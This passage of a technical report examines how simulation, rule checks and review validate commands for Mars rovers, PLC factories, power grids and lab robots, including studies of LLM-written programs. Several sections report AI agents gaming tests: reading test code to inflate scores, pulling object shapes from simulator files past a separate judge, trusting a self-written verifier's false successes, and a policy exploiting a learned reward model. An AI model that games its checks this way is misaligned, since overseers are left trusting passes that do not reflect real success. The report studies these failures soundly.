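The everyday simulator is SSim (Surface Simulation). JPL first developed it for Curiosity as part of RSVP, the suite of planning tools in which rover planners write their sequences. SSim is very probably the "digital twin" in JPL's account of the December 2025 drives.

SSim runs the rover's flight software on an ordinary computer. For each run it needs:

- the command sequences
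- elevation maps of the terrain
- the starting positions of the rover's moving parts
- the settings and other data stored in the rover's memory
- any files on the rover that the sequences use

It produces a history of the rover's motion, the duration of each command, and the messages that the flight software would log.

The simulation needs the rover's stored data because the same command can behave differently under different settings. If somebody changed a driving limit last week, today's simulation has to include the change. For Curiosity, engineers wrote scripts that pieced the stored settings together from telemetry, which was laborious and error-prone. Perseverance instead sends back a raw copy of the relevant memory. Its processor arranges data differently from ground computers, so a program called NPM Direct determines the arrangement from the flight software, decodes the copy and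 rewrites it for SSim.

According to Verma and colleagues, the decoded copy contains several hundred thousand variables. This may be the source of the 500,000 variables mentioned in accounts of the December 2025 drives. If so, most of them describe the rover's state before it set off and have little to do with hazards along the route.

JPL Robotics' *User Interfaces* gives SSim's speed as "thousands of times real time". Verma and colleagues similarly report that a plan for three Martian days takes a couple of minutes to simulate, which is about 2,200 times faster than the rover would carry it out. The team makes about 60 runs in a planning day, averaging 20 seconds each, for a total of about 20 minutes of computing. Sixty rehearsals of the two-and-a-half-hour drive of 10 December would take more than six days at the rover's own pace.

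This speed lets planners revise a route after seeing it simulated. A planner places waypoints on a 3D map in a program called MobSketch, which expands them into flight commands. SSim runs the commands, and the predicted track appears on the same map. If the track passes too close to a rock, the planner moves a waypoint and runs the simulation again. On earlier rovers, planners had to settle the route sooner to leave time for adjusting the commands by hand.

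JPL Robotics says the mission uses SSim to validate all of its sequences, as well as to help planners write them. If the engineers followed that practice in December 2025, they simulated the final, edited plan. Another run would have taken them very little effort.

SSim also helps check flight rules that forbid command X in condition Y. It predicts the rover's state at each moment, so a checker can look up whether Y will hold when X runs. The check's reliability depends on the accuracy of that prediction.

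Another planning program, ArmSketch, applies some rules as it writes commands. For example, a camera on the arm must not point above the horizon with its dust cover open. If ArmSketch can't find a movement that keeps the camera pointing down, it adds commands to close the cover and reopen it afterwards. It also offers planners only arm positions that are reachable and free of collisions. By October 2022 it had generated 233 of the rover's 300 arm sequences. But planners generally don't use it to recover from faults or for other one-time activities, and judging by Meshkat's figures, errors seem to be more common when operations are unfamiliar.

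The simulator is also used to find faults in the flight software. Test programs feed SSim random sequences of the rover's commands and watch for crashes and other unexpected behaviour. This technique, called fuzzing, has found tens of fatal bugs in the flight software, as well as some in SSim. It is useful largely because an engineer reviewing sensible sequences would be unlikely to think of most of the random ones.

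### InSight's files, and what reviewers see

A faultless sequence can still fail because something it needs isn't on the spacecraft. Suppose sequence A starts sequence B, but an earlier clean-up command has deleted B. A static check of A won't reveal the problem, nor will a simulation set up with B already present.

*Reducing Risk of InSight Surface Operations Through High-Fidelity Command Sequence Modeling* (Khan, Lever and colleagues, 2021) reports that missions before InSight, a JPL lander that studied the interior of Mars, did not normally model each file upload and deletion at the time it was due to happen. InSight's team did, so their model predicted which files would be on board at any time and would show when one file called another that was missing. The team could also avoid sending files that the lander already had.

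More detailed simulation produces more output, and Khan and colleagues write that nobody can review all of it. On a daily schedule, reviewers have to find an error, diagnose it, and check the corrected version before the commands are due. The InSight team therefore built review products that condense the results so operators can search and read them quickly.

A condensed simulation report is effectively part of the release check, because reviewers may approve a sequence if the report omits a failure that the simulation predicted. They may also miss a real warning if the report buries it among harmless ones.

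### Starting a factory before it exists

Commissioning is the stage when engineers switch on a new machine and get its control program working. In virtual commissioning, they do as much of this as they can beforehand by connecting the control program to a simulated machine. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists commercial tools from Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric. The Siemens version links three programs, which simulate the controller, the devices wired to it, and the moving machine in 3D.

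The simulation runs in a closed loop. The controller sets its outputs, the simulated machine moves, the machine's sensors produce new inputs, and the controller runs again. An engineer could instead enter the inputs by hand and watch the outputs, but then no simulated machine would respond to the program.

Simulation can catch timing errors that a check on command order misses. Suppose a program closes a gripper, waits half a second and raises a lift. The commands are valid and in the right order, so they would satisfy a rule such as "never lift before closing the gripper". But on a cold morning the gripper might take 0.7 seconds to close. A closed-loop simulation with that delay would show the lift rising without the workpiece. The program can avoid this by waiting for a sensor to confirm the grip instead of waiting a fixed time.

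### Switching a power line

When power-grid operators disconnect a line for maintenance, its power shifts at once to other lines, which may overheat. Operators can first simulate the disconnection in a power-flow model, which calculates the flow on each line from the network's layout, generation and demand.

It isn't enough for the grid to withstand the switching. It should also withstand the sudden failure of any one remaining line or generator, a standard known as N−1. Suppose three identical lines carry 240 megawatts (MW) into a city, and each can safely carry 130 MW:

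| Lines in service | Load on each line | Load on each line after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 80 MW | 120 MW |
| Two, after the switching | 120 MW | 240 MW |

If operators open one line, the other two stay within their limit, so a simulation of the switching alone shows no problem. But if either of those two then fails, the last one carries almost twice its limit. To detect this, operators have to simulate the switching and then every possible failure after it, which can mean thousands of runs on a real network.

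Researchers have begun giving this work to language models. An agent in *GridMind* (2025) removes each element of the transmission network in turn, runs a power-flow program and interprets the results. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) describes an agent that runs many such cases in parallel, since most earlier agents ran one simulation at a time.

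In *Grid-Agent* (2025), a language model plans how to relieve an overloaded or unstable network, and a second agent tries the plan on a separate copy of the grid in a power-flow program. A third agent checks that the plan solved the problem without creating another. GridDebugAgent, described in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), repeats a similar cycle, up to 50 times, until no line exceeds its limit and every voltage is within 5 percent of nominal. A network can meet both conditions and still fail the N−1 test, as in the example of the three lines, so a gate for real switching would also have to include the failure cases.

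Restricting what the model can write also helps. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to choose which lines to open when a utility cuts power to reduce wildfire risk. The model answers in a fixed format, so ordinary grid-analysis tools can read and check each proposal.

A correctly formatted command can still be unsafe. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) ran the same proposed actions through a format check and a power-flow check on a standard 14-node test network. In 500 trials that represented attacks, the format check released all 421 unsafe actions and the power-flow check released none. Both results follow largely from the test's design, because every action was well formed and the same grid model both checked the actions and determined which were unsafe. A random program, not a language model, chose the actions. The power-flow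 check made mistakes when Rafy gave it an inaccurate model of the grid. The test illustrates what a format check can miss, but it isn't a good estimate of how often a real gate would fail.

### Control programs written by AI

Factories provide better evidence on how much simulation adds, because researchers can test many AI-written programs on the same tasks. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a language model write, check and repair a PLC program. One of their two tests had 65 tasks that required the model to add control logic to an existing industrial project.

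Tu and colleagues ran each finished program alongside a hidden correct one, in up to six situations, and scored how closely the outputs agreed, from 0 to 100. A program that failed to compile scored zero. To see what each kind of check contributed, they added the checks one at a time, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Checks available to the model | Programs that compiled | Output score |
|---|---|---|
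| None | 64.6% | 23.1 |
| Review against the written requirement | 70.8% | 30.3 |
| The same, plus a compiler | 83.1% | 43.7 |
| The same, plus running the program | 84.6% | 54.1 |

The last step hardly changed how many programs compiled, but it raised the output score by 10.4 points. One case from a coking plant shows why. The program had to set a value to 500 when the flow was low and to 2,500 when the flow sensor failed. One AI-written version compiled without error but set the value to 2,500 in both situations, which the agent discovered by running it with a simulated low flow. The agent then corrected the program and repeated the checks, because SemaPLC discards all earlier results after any edit.

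Running the program also covered a gap in formal verification. In a separate set of programs that SemaPLC wrote, the model checker could not prove or disprove any of the 174 properties of programs with a certain kind of timer. The gap is serious because timers are common in industrial control, although another model checker might do better.

Across seven language models, SemaPLC's average output score was 52.2, compared with 31.4 for the best rival system. This is a large improvement, but the programs are still far from fit to control equipment such as a furnace. Even with all the checks on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's programs produced wrong values in 24.4 percent of the outcomes. The checks also raised the average number of requests to the model from about 9 to 48 per task.

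SemaPLC's agent sets the inputs itself, so its tests don't include a plant that responds. PLCWorld, by Kim and colleagues, includes one in its 100 tasks, which require a program to move equipment or handle workpieces in a closed-loop simulation. Varying conditions such as starting positions and response times produced 473 cases in all. Six language models wrote three programs for each task, without being able to run or revise them.

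GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96 percent of the easy cases, which involve a single function, such as moving a table to a position. It did as well on the medium cases (84.09 percent), which combine several functions in one job, but succeeded in only 24.51 percent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. The main obstacle therefore seems to be jobs competing for the same equipment, such as a lift, rather than the number of steps.

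Kim and colleagues count safety violations separately because a program can finish its job and still break a safety rule. On the hard motion tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65 percent of runs. Static checks missed many problems. Of the GPT-5.5 programs that passed a check of their format, inputs and outputs, 37 percent still failed or broke a safety rule.

Kim and colleagues also tested four systems that check and repair their own programs, including SemaPLC, each with GPT-5.5 as the language model. By the published rates and case counts, GPT-5.5 alone succeeded in 289 of the 473 cases, while the four systems succeeded in between 250 and 298, with SemaPLC at 262. SemaPLC's advantage on its own tests did not carry over to these cases. Kim and colleagues had to adapt the systems and limit their budgets, so the results don't establish how well the original systems would perform.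 But they are what one would expect if the systems' own checks rarely include a plant that responds to the program.

A program can pass its formal checks and still fail in simulation. In one case, a gripper had to hand a workpiece to a receiver. The program waited for the receiver to confirm delivery before releasing the workpiece, but the receiver could confirm only after the gripper had let go. The system, Agents4PLC, had based its formal properties on the same misunderstanding, so the program satisfied them. In the simulated plant, the gripper never released the workpiece.

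PLCWorld has limits of its own. It doesn't model contact forces, and nobody has compared its responses with measurements from real equipment.

### Laboratory robots and X-ray instruments

In laboratories, simulation and written rules catch different mistakes. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models plan an experiment and turn it into commands for several robots, including an arm that carries sample plates between machines. A static check confirms that the robots in the file exist, can perform the requested actions and have been given arguments that fit. The commands then run in a 3D simulation of the laboratory.

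The simulation can detect a collision, a plate that isn't in its expected place, or a position the arm can't reach. It stops at the first error and describes the problem in plain English, and the language model tries again. PRISM produced a DNA-copying experiment that then ran on the real robots from start to finish without human intervention. The laboratory lacked some of the equipment for a longer cell-staining experiment, so an expert reviewed that plan instead.

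Hsu and colleagues don't simulate liquids, chemistry or biology, and a researcher still reviews each protocol that passes. A robot that reuses a dirty pipette tip would presumably pass the simulation, because its arm would move the same way with a clean one. AEGIS, the rule checker for laboratory programs, looks for that mistake but has no rule about an arm's reach, so a laboratory would need both AEGIS and the simulation.

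van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *EnvTrace*, used a much simpler simulation at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays for experiments. Their digital twin of one experimental station accepts the same commands as the real instruments and keeps track of motor positions, but doesn't produce detector images or model heat accurately. They ran AI-written code and a reference solution in it and compared the two logs of what changed, and when.

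A sample-scanning task gives an example of an error that can be found in such a log. The instruction was to cover a grid from 0 to 0.3 millimetres across and 0 to 0.6 millimetres up. The model Athene-v2 wrote a loop with the right numbers but used "move by" instead of "move to". Both commands exist and the numbers are reasonable, so a static check would pass the program. When the program runs, each move adds to the last, and a sample that starts at zero ends 1.8 millimetres across and 3.6 millimetres up.

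The study tested 31 models, counting variants, on 116 simple tasks and 20 that needed loops or conditions. On the harder tasks, most of the leading commercial models scored between 80 and 91 out of 100. Two scientists who work at such stations scored 93.5 and 84.6. Under a stricter test that required almost identical logs, no model passed more than 60 percent of the tasks, and the scientists passed 55 and 40 percent.

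These strict results are not error rates, because a valid program can lose points when its log differs from the reference. In the scanning task, GPT-5 sometimes covered the same grid in a zigzag, which saves motor movement, but one such program scored only 65. Operators who used this comparison as a gate would wrongly block that program. The scientists also debugged their code in the simulator before submitting it, a chance the models didn't have.

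### Agents that try each move on a simulated plant

In the studies above, a model writes a whole program and a simulation tests it. An agent running a plant could instead test each action just before taking it. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes this approach for chemical plants. When a measurement leaves its normal range, a language model proposes a response, a digital twin predicts the result, and a validator checks it against the plant's limits. If the validator rejects the proposal, the model receives the reasons and tries again. After a set number of failures, control passes to a cautious backup policy or to a person.

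The planning test used 180 randomly generated maps of a plant's possible states, with between 4 and 25 states each. The model had to find a route from a fault back to normal operation, using only the permitted steps. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found a valid route every time within five corrections. The validator had an exact list of the permitted steps, which makes this result less impressive. With an imperfect simulation, each new attempt would also give a bad plan another chance to pass.

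In a second test, the system controlled two small laboratory heaters about as well as a conventional controller. Vyas and Mercangöz found that the cycle of checking and correction was critical to this result. They traced some of the remaining failures to the language model's crude estimates of how the heaters would respond.

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) draws on five studies of production systems. The language model agents carried out most of the planned tasks correctly, but they depended on a precise digital description of the plant, and people still had to step in when safety was at stake.

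## What a simulated pass shows

A pass in simulation is a result about a model of the machine. Before concluding that the command sequence will go well on the machine itself, an operator has to assume four more things:

- The model includes every effect that matters.
- The simulation starts from the machine's true state, and that state is still current when the machine acts.
- The success test measures what the operator wants.
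- The search for a sequence did not favour this one because it exploits a flaw in the model or the test.

Suppose an AI model writes a program for a robot arm to put a full cup of coffee on a tray, and the program passes in simulation. The real arm could still spill the coffee for any one of several reasons. The simulator may treat the cup as a solid block, which can't spill. Somebody may have moved the tray since the camera last recorded it. The success test may check only that the cup is touching the tray, so a cup lying on its side would pass. Or the AI model may have tried two hundred versions and kept one that balances the cup on the tray's rim, where simulated cups happen not to tip.

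### What a pass does to the odds

Suppose that 2 percent of sequences are faulty, and that the simulation catches 90 percent of the faulty ones and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the good ones. Of 10,000 sequences, these remain:

| Stage | Faulty | Good | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| After the simulation | 20 | 9,310 | 0.21% |
| After a second, independent check of the same quality | 2 | 8,845 | 0.02% |
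| After a second check that blocks exactly the same sequences | 20 | 9,310 | 0.21% |

The simulation cuts the fault rate by a factor of about nine. It also blocks 670 sequences, 490 of them good, so almost three-quarters of its alarms are false.

If *f* is the share of faulty sequences, *c* the share of faults caught and *b* the share of good sequences blocked, the faulty share after a pass is:

*f*(1 − *c*) / [ *f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) ]

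The value of a pass therefore depends on who or what wrote the sequence. About three-quarters of GPT-5.5's programs failed the hard factory tasks in PLCWorld. If *f* is 75 percent and the simulation is the same, 24 percent of the programs that pass would be faulty.

A second check is independent only if it catches the faults that the simulation missed as often as it catches any others. Checks rarely meet this condition fully. For example, two simulators that use the same terrain map will both miss a sand ripple that isn't on it. If the second check caught only 30 percent of the 20 faults that the first one missed, 14 would remain instead of 2. The JPL engineers' review of Claude's Mars route was useful partly because they used images that Claude didn't have.

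The 90 percent also applies only to the kind of recordings it came from. Wan and colleagues point out this limit on measured agreement rates in *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robots. For example, *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) describes a learned critic that scores driving policies. Its false-positive rate was 16.4 percent at first but 38.3 percent in Boston, which was not one of its training cities.

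### From the simulator to the robot

Researchers rarely measure whether a program's success in simulation carries over to the robot, according to the survey by Li and colleagues. *Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few direct counts. One AI agent rebuilt 18 robot workspaces in simulation from video, and another wrote programs for a task in each. All 18 simulated scenes passed a check of depth and colour. The programs solved 10 of the 18 tasks in simulation and 8 of those 10 on the real robot.

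With only ten tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent. The agent could also look at the real scene and retry when something went wrong, which a command file sent to a spacecraft can't do.

In the same study, an older method, Code as Policies, succeeded in 50.0 percent of cases in simulation and 25.6 percent on the robot. Averages like these are weaker evidence than a count of how many tasks that succeeded in simulation also succeeded on the robot. If a method solved tasks A and B in simulation but B and C on the robot, the two averages would be equal, although only one of the two simulated successes carried over.

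In *ReSkill*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested programs that could not change after they left the simulator. They ran each of eight tasks ten times in a simulated reconstruction of the scene and ten times on a real two-armed robot. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. On six of the tasks, they succeeded in all 60 simulated trials but failed in 8 of the 60 real ones, or 13 percent.

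The simulation correctly identified the two hardest tasks, sweeping a block into a dustpan and passing a block between the arms, but it was less accurate about how often the robot would fail. Of the 18 real failures, six began with the cameras or the software that picks out objects, for instance when a reflection hid an object. Eight occurred during contact, as when the brush lost the block. In the other four, the program moved on from a step too early or too late.

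Skills developed in simulation can still clearly improve a real robot's performance. In *EmbodiedRSI* (2026), adding code and skills from simulation to an existing robot policy raised its real-world success rate across five tasks from 46.0 to 71.3 percent, with no further adaptation. One task, in which the robot had to push out the poker chip whose value times five equals 100, accounted for 16 of the 25 points, as success there rose from 10 to 90 percent. That task involves arithmetic, which is the same in simulation and in reality, so the overall gain is only partly evidence that simulated contact and motion carry over.

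### A controller that passed in replay and failed sixteen times

An endoscope is a flexible tube with a camera at its tip. *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI coding agent to build a controller to line up a motorised endoscope with an opening and then push it in. One part, trained on recordings of steering, bent the tip towards the target. A second part commanded forward motion after four predictions in a row that little bending was needed.

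The agent checked the design offline by replaying recorded images to the controller and examining the commands it would have sent. The results seemed to support the design, because the controller allowed forward motion more often when the endoscope was well aligned.

All 16 insertion attempts on the real endoscope failed and ended in an emergency stop. The endoscope lunged forward, typically 0.15 seconds into the attempt, and the controller had no rule for stopping on contact.

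Replay could not have revealed the lunge because the recorded images stay the same whatever the controller commands, while on the real machine each movement changes the next camera image. The recordings also came from separate steering and navigation tasks, so none contained the abrupt switch from one to the other. A closed-loop simulation with realistic contact might have exposed both problems. The 0 out of 16 result is therefore evidence against relying on replay, and only indirectly against simulation.

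### The wrong starting conditions

A simulation can model every relevant effect and still mislead because its starting conditions are wrong. A rover's battery may be at 80 percent when the operators run the simulation and 60 percent when the rover sets off. Rerunning the simulation with fresh telemetry shortly before the commands are released reduces this problem, though even fresh telemetry from Mars is several minutes old.

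A program may also rely on an assumption about the setup that nobody checks. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents improve robot programs through practice, using 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. They introduced a hidden hardware fault in some of the simulated tasks. Programs written by Claude Opus 5 still succeeded about 90 percent of the time when the fault left the main camera in place, because they located the object again before each movement. When the camera had moved, success fell to 9 percent because the programs converted pixels to positions using the camera's old location without checking it.

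Testing from many starting positions helps only if they include the hard ones. On the physical robot, agents practised until they succeeded ten times in a row, resetting the scene themselves between attempts. Six practice runs reached that mark, but only one of the resulting programs then succeeded in all ten scenes that a human operator set up, and two succeeded in only four.

The agents' own resets made practice too easy. In one task the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position. Only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 starts. A generator that chooses its own simulated test cases could also make its tests too easy.

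### When the success test is wrong

In an early example, *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation* (2023), Inagaki and colleagues had GPT-4 write scripts for the OT-2, the pipetting robot whose programs AEGIS checks. They returned errors from the manufacturer's simulator to GPT-4 for up to five rounds. For a simple job, changing the medium in a cell culture, 12 of 17 sessions produced a script that the simulator accepted. Li and colleagues recount that, for a longer procedure, one script ran without errors only because it worked around them and did not perform the required operations.

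GPT-4 is long out of date, but the weakness was in the test. "No errors" is a condition that an empty script also meets.

More careful tests have mistakes too. Li and colleagues describe a 2026 audit of seven robot simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One success test counted a bottle as placed in the bin when the robot had knocked it off the table. Other bugs made good programs fail. After the auditors' corrections, one method's score on a set of tasks rose from 0.4 to 53.2 percent.

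A test can also accurately measure whether a robot completes its task without measuring how it does so. In another benchmark covered by the survey, robot policies that completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks still behaved unsafely in 18 to 28 percent of episodes.

The risk grows when the generator writes its own test. In one part of SEAR, an agent practised in simulation with no outside judge, so it wrote a program to check whether the robot had placed an object correctly. It tuned this verifier on sixteen episodes. In the three failures, the object had not moved, so a verifier that only detected movement would have classified all sixteen correctly.

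The verifier then reported 699 successes, 91 percent of them wrong. The agent stopped as soon as the verifier reported success, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent also saved the result in its notes as a fact, and later sessions relied on it. This run scored 4.6 percent, while two runs with the same setup but without that verifier scored 15.5 and 23.6 percent. Wang and colleagues found that identical setups often give very different scores, so the verifier may not explain the whole gap.

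Even a program that mostly works can pass its own checks and still fail the task. On one ReSkill task, putting tools into slots, 176 of the last 202 simulated episodes succeeded. Of the 26 that failed, 24 had passed the program's own checks at every step. Sun and colleagues found these failures only because they tested the whole task separately.

Some tests measure a stand-in for success that is easier to measure, such as how closely a controller's commands match recorded demonstrations. *EBV-CAN* (2026) measured this for four endoscope controllers and then tried each one 240 times on a physical setup. The controller with the smallest error (0.056) succeeded once, while the one with the largest (0.092) succeeded 183 times. The other two tied at 0.061 but succeeded 10 and 39 times.

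Ng and colleagues found a possible reason in their recordings. A rule that ignored the camera and repeated the previous recorded command had a smaller error than their trained controllers. Commands change little from one moment to the next, so a controller can score well on this measure without being able to steer.

### Search finds the flaws

Simulation is most attractive when a generator can test many candidates with little computation, but picking the best of many makes a pass weaker evidence. Suppose a planner simulates ten routes that all really pass 30 centimetres from the nearest rock, and each predicted clearance has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. If the planner picks the route with the largest predicted clearance, that prediction will be too high by 7.7 centimetres on average, because the planner has selected for errors that make a route look safer. With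 a hundred routes, the average overestimate rises to 12.5 centimetres, even though the simulator is just as accurate.

Retries have a similar effect. Suppose an AI model can't solve a task and keeps submitting different faulty programs, each with a 10 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 41 percent after five attempts and 88 percent after twenty.

A generator that can read its test can score higher without doing the task better. Li and colleagues describe an experiment on 16 simulated tasks whose success tests didn't match their instructions. One AI learner could read the tests' code, and another learned only whether each attempt had passed. On the flawed tests, the first scored 51.6 percent and the second 27.8 percent. When the researchers judged the same attempts by tests that followed the instructions, the first scored 45.0 percent and the second 47.2 percent.

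Hiding the test from the agent helps. In SEAR, a separate judge grades each finished program from starting positions the agent has never seen, and ignores the program's own claims of success. Agents still found ways around the separation, such as reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files.

#### Training against a learned judge

Selection can make a specific kind of failure more common even while overall success improves. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, an AI model that estimates the probability of success from eight images of an attempt.

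Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 to 27.4 percent. It also raised failures from opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1 to 25.0 percent of attempts. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the drawers, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

Robometer had looked reliable beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time. But most of the failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 percent of the time.

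The standard theory of this kind of training explains the result. In the ideal case, training multiplies the frequency of each attempt by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the attempt's score and β controls how far the policy may move from where it started. The frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 100 percent. Here is a simplified calculation with β = 0.5, in which every attempt gets the average score for its type:

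| Outcome | Before | Average score | Multiplier | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.3% |

Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though they score slightly lower than successes, because they only have to score above the average of the attempts they replace. Most of those attempts are failures that scored very little.

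The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3 percent of trials before training, 24.2 percent after training with Robometer, and 10.0 percent after training with the simulator's record.

Luo and colleagues also offer a fix. After each simulated attempt, they returned every drawer not named in the instruction to its original position, rendered the images again, and had Robometer score the new images. Among the untrained policy's attempts, the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. After training with the new scores, success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

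They could also predict the problem by scoring the untrained policy's attempts. All nine of their predictions held, and they made seven of them before training. The evidence covers only two tasks. According to Li and colleagues, nobody has yet systematically measured the effect when an AI model searches among programs instead of adjusting a policy.

Better generators may also change which faults a judge misses. In another experiment from the survey, researchers improved a robot controller without using an AI judge's verdicts. The judge accepted 31.1 percent of one type of failure before the improvement and 50.0 percent afterward. The controller still produced fewer false passes overall, because it failed much less often. But an operator who assumed the judge still caught the same share of failures would have overestimated the benefit.

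### Known errors and safety margins

Engineers can rely on an imperfect simulation if its errors are known and the safety margins cover them, which is a good reply to much of the above. If a rover usually ends up within a few centimetres of its predicted path, a plan that stays 20 centimetres from every rock can tolerate the difference. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, one large enough for the rover to hit a rock would occur about once in 30,000 times. The margin also has to cover the error introduced by choosing the best-looking route, which would use up 7.7 of the 20 centimetres in the example of the ten routes.

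Extra clearance works for effects that the model includes but gets slightly wrong, not for effects that it omits. For example, it would not have saved Mars Polar Lander from its false landing signal. Past errors are also a poor guide to new conditions, such as sand in which the wheels slip more than they ever have.

Operators can therefore limit the questions they use a simulator to answer. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), an AI agent that programs a robot sets up each simulation to answer one defined question. The agent might simulate two paths to see which avoids an obstruction, but test the grasp's reliability on the robot itself. If the robot's behavior then differs from the simulation in a way that matters, the agent reconsiders the simulation's assumptions as well as the program.

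### Comparing predictions with telemetry

To learn a simulator's errors, operators have to save its predictions and compare them with what the machine reports. They line up the two records in time and subtract one from the other. Here is an invented example for a rover's battery:

| Minutes into the drive | Predicted charge | Reported charge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 30 | 84% | 82% | −2 |
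| 60 | 78% | 74% | −4 |
| 90 | 72% | 66% | −6 |

How the gap between predicted and actual charge changes over time suggests its cause. Here the gap grows steadily because the rover uses 8 points of charge every half hour instead of the predicted 6. A constant gap would suggest that the simulation started with the wrong charge, and a sudden jump would suggest that the cause was something the rover did at that moment. If the gap on earlier drives was nearly always within 1 point, the 2-point gap at 30 minutes is already a reason to investigate.

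The engineers can then correct the model and run the same drive again. A match is encouraging but doesn't prove that they found the cause, since either stiffer wheels or a heater left on could drain the battery equally fast. A better test is to predict a drive that they didn't use to make the correction.

Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*, had AI agents do this kind of correction for a two-armed robot. An agent first builds a rough simulation of the workspace from an image and uses it to develop a set of basic robot skills. It then gets five trials on the real robot, about ten minutes in all. After each trial it goes through these steps:

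1. It runs the same program in simulation and compares the real and simulated records.
2. If the simulation doesn't reproduce the behaviour that mattered, it changes the simulator and runs the program again.
3. It proposes several explanations for what went wrong and writes a repair for each.
4. It tests the repairs in the corrected simulator, both on the failed trial and on other tasks.
5. It chooses a repair, or keeps the old version, for the next real trial.

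The final programs succeeded in 26 of 30 real attempts at putting plates in a container, folding a towel, and scanning and storing objects. The best competing method succeeded in 3, though Hu and colleagues had to reimplement some of the competing methods.

A second simulator stood in for the real robot so that the steps could be tested separately. On the scanning tasks, skills from the first simulator almost never worked in the second at first. With five trials, the full method reached 85 percent success. When the agent repaired its programs directly, without going back to the first simulator, success reached 58 percent. The uncorrected first simulator therefore predicted success poorly, but it was still useful for developing skills and choosing repairs.

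The agent itself judges whether the real and simulated records match, so it may accept a correction that reproduces a failure for the wrong reason. The next real trial can reveal this mistake. SimEX therefore needs a machine that can fail several times without serious damage, and a person to reset the scene after each trial.

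## Signoff by people and by automated reviewers

Once a command sequence has passed its rule checks and simulations, somebody with the authority to release it still has to sign it off. The approver may be doing any of three things:

- checking the commands for errors
- judging whether they serve the right goal
- accepting responsibility for what happens

A colleague who signs off on a rover drive may catch a turn in the wrong direction but not check whether the drive leads to the right rock. If the colleague checks neither, the signature records only who is responsible for the drive.

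An automated reviewer is a program, often an AI model, that judges a proposed action before a person does or in place of one. It can look for errors and compare the action with a stated goal. It can't accept responsibility, which stays with the people who chose to rely on it.

### Who approves a rover's commands

Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016), in *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, describe how the Curiosity team approved its commands. Planning took a shift of about ten hours, and the team made a series of decisions along the way:

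| Meeting | What the team decides |
|---|---|
| Science Operations Working Group | Which activities fit the available time, energy and data volume |
| Activity Plan Approval Meeting | Whether to approve the plan and start writing sequences for it |
| Master / Submaster Walkthrough | Whether the sequences that run the rover's day work together |
| Sequence Report Walkthrough | What to do about each flight-rule issue that the checks raised |
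| Command Approval Meeting | Whether to send the finished files to the rover |

The team settles most questions about goals in the first two meetings, before anyone has written the final sequences. The later meetings are mainly about errors. This order saves work because changing the destination after the sequences are finished would mean rewriting and rechecking them.

*My first day roving on Mars*, a trainee's account of one planning shift, shows people judging a plan this way. A scientist asked whether the rover could raise its arm and drive over a rock. The lead planner refused because it was too risky, and the team chose to drive up to the rock, stop and take more pictures. The shift ended with a walk-through in which people called out "check!" Calling "check" takes no more effort than clicking a button, so its value depends on the work each person did beforehand.

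Much of that work happens in pairs. *Learning To Drive The Mars Rovers* (Cooper, 2006) explains that one planner on the Spirit and Opportunity missions wrote the sequences and another checked them. The checker negotiated changes until "willing to take ownership" of the result, so the same person looked for errors and accepted responsibility. Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet* gives the second planner a looser role, as an adviser to the first. An adviser can improve a sequence while it is still a draft, but is more likely to share the writer's assumptions.

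#### What the planners see

Perseverance's planners see the simulated track along with zones they have drawn on the 3D map. They use these zones to tell the rover where it must stay and where it must not go, which protects it from hazards that its navigation software can't recognise from the shape of the ground.

A complex activity can require thousands of commands, too many for people to review one by one. Planners therefore build sequences from macros, which are templates that expand a few choices into a block of commands. The Perseverance team reviews and approves the macros in advance, according to *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022). When somebody proposes a change to one macro, developers test the whole library to see what else would change. The daily reviewers can then concentrate on the choices specific to that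 day. However, a mistake in an approved macro can reach every sequence that uses it.

#### How planners qualify

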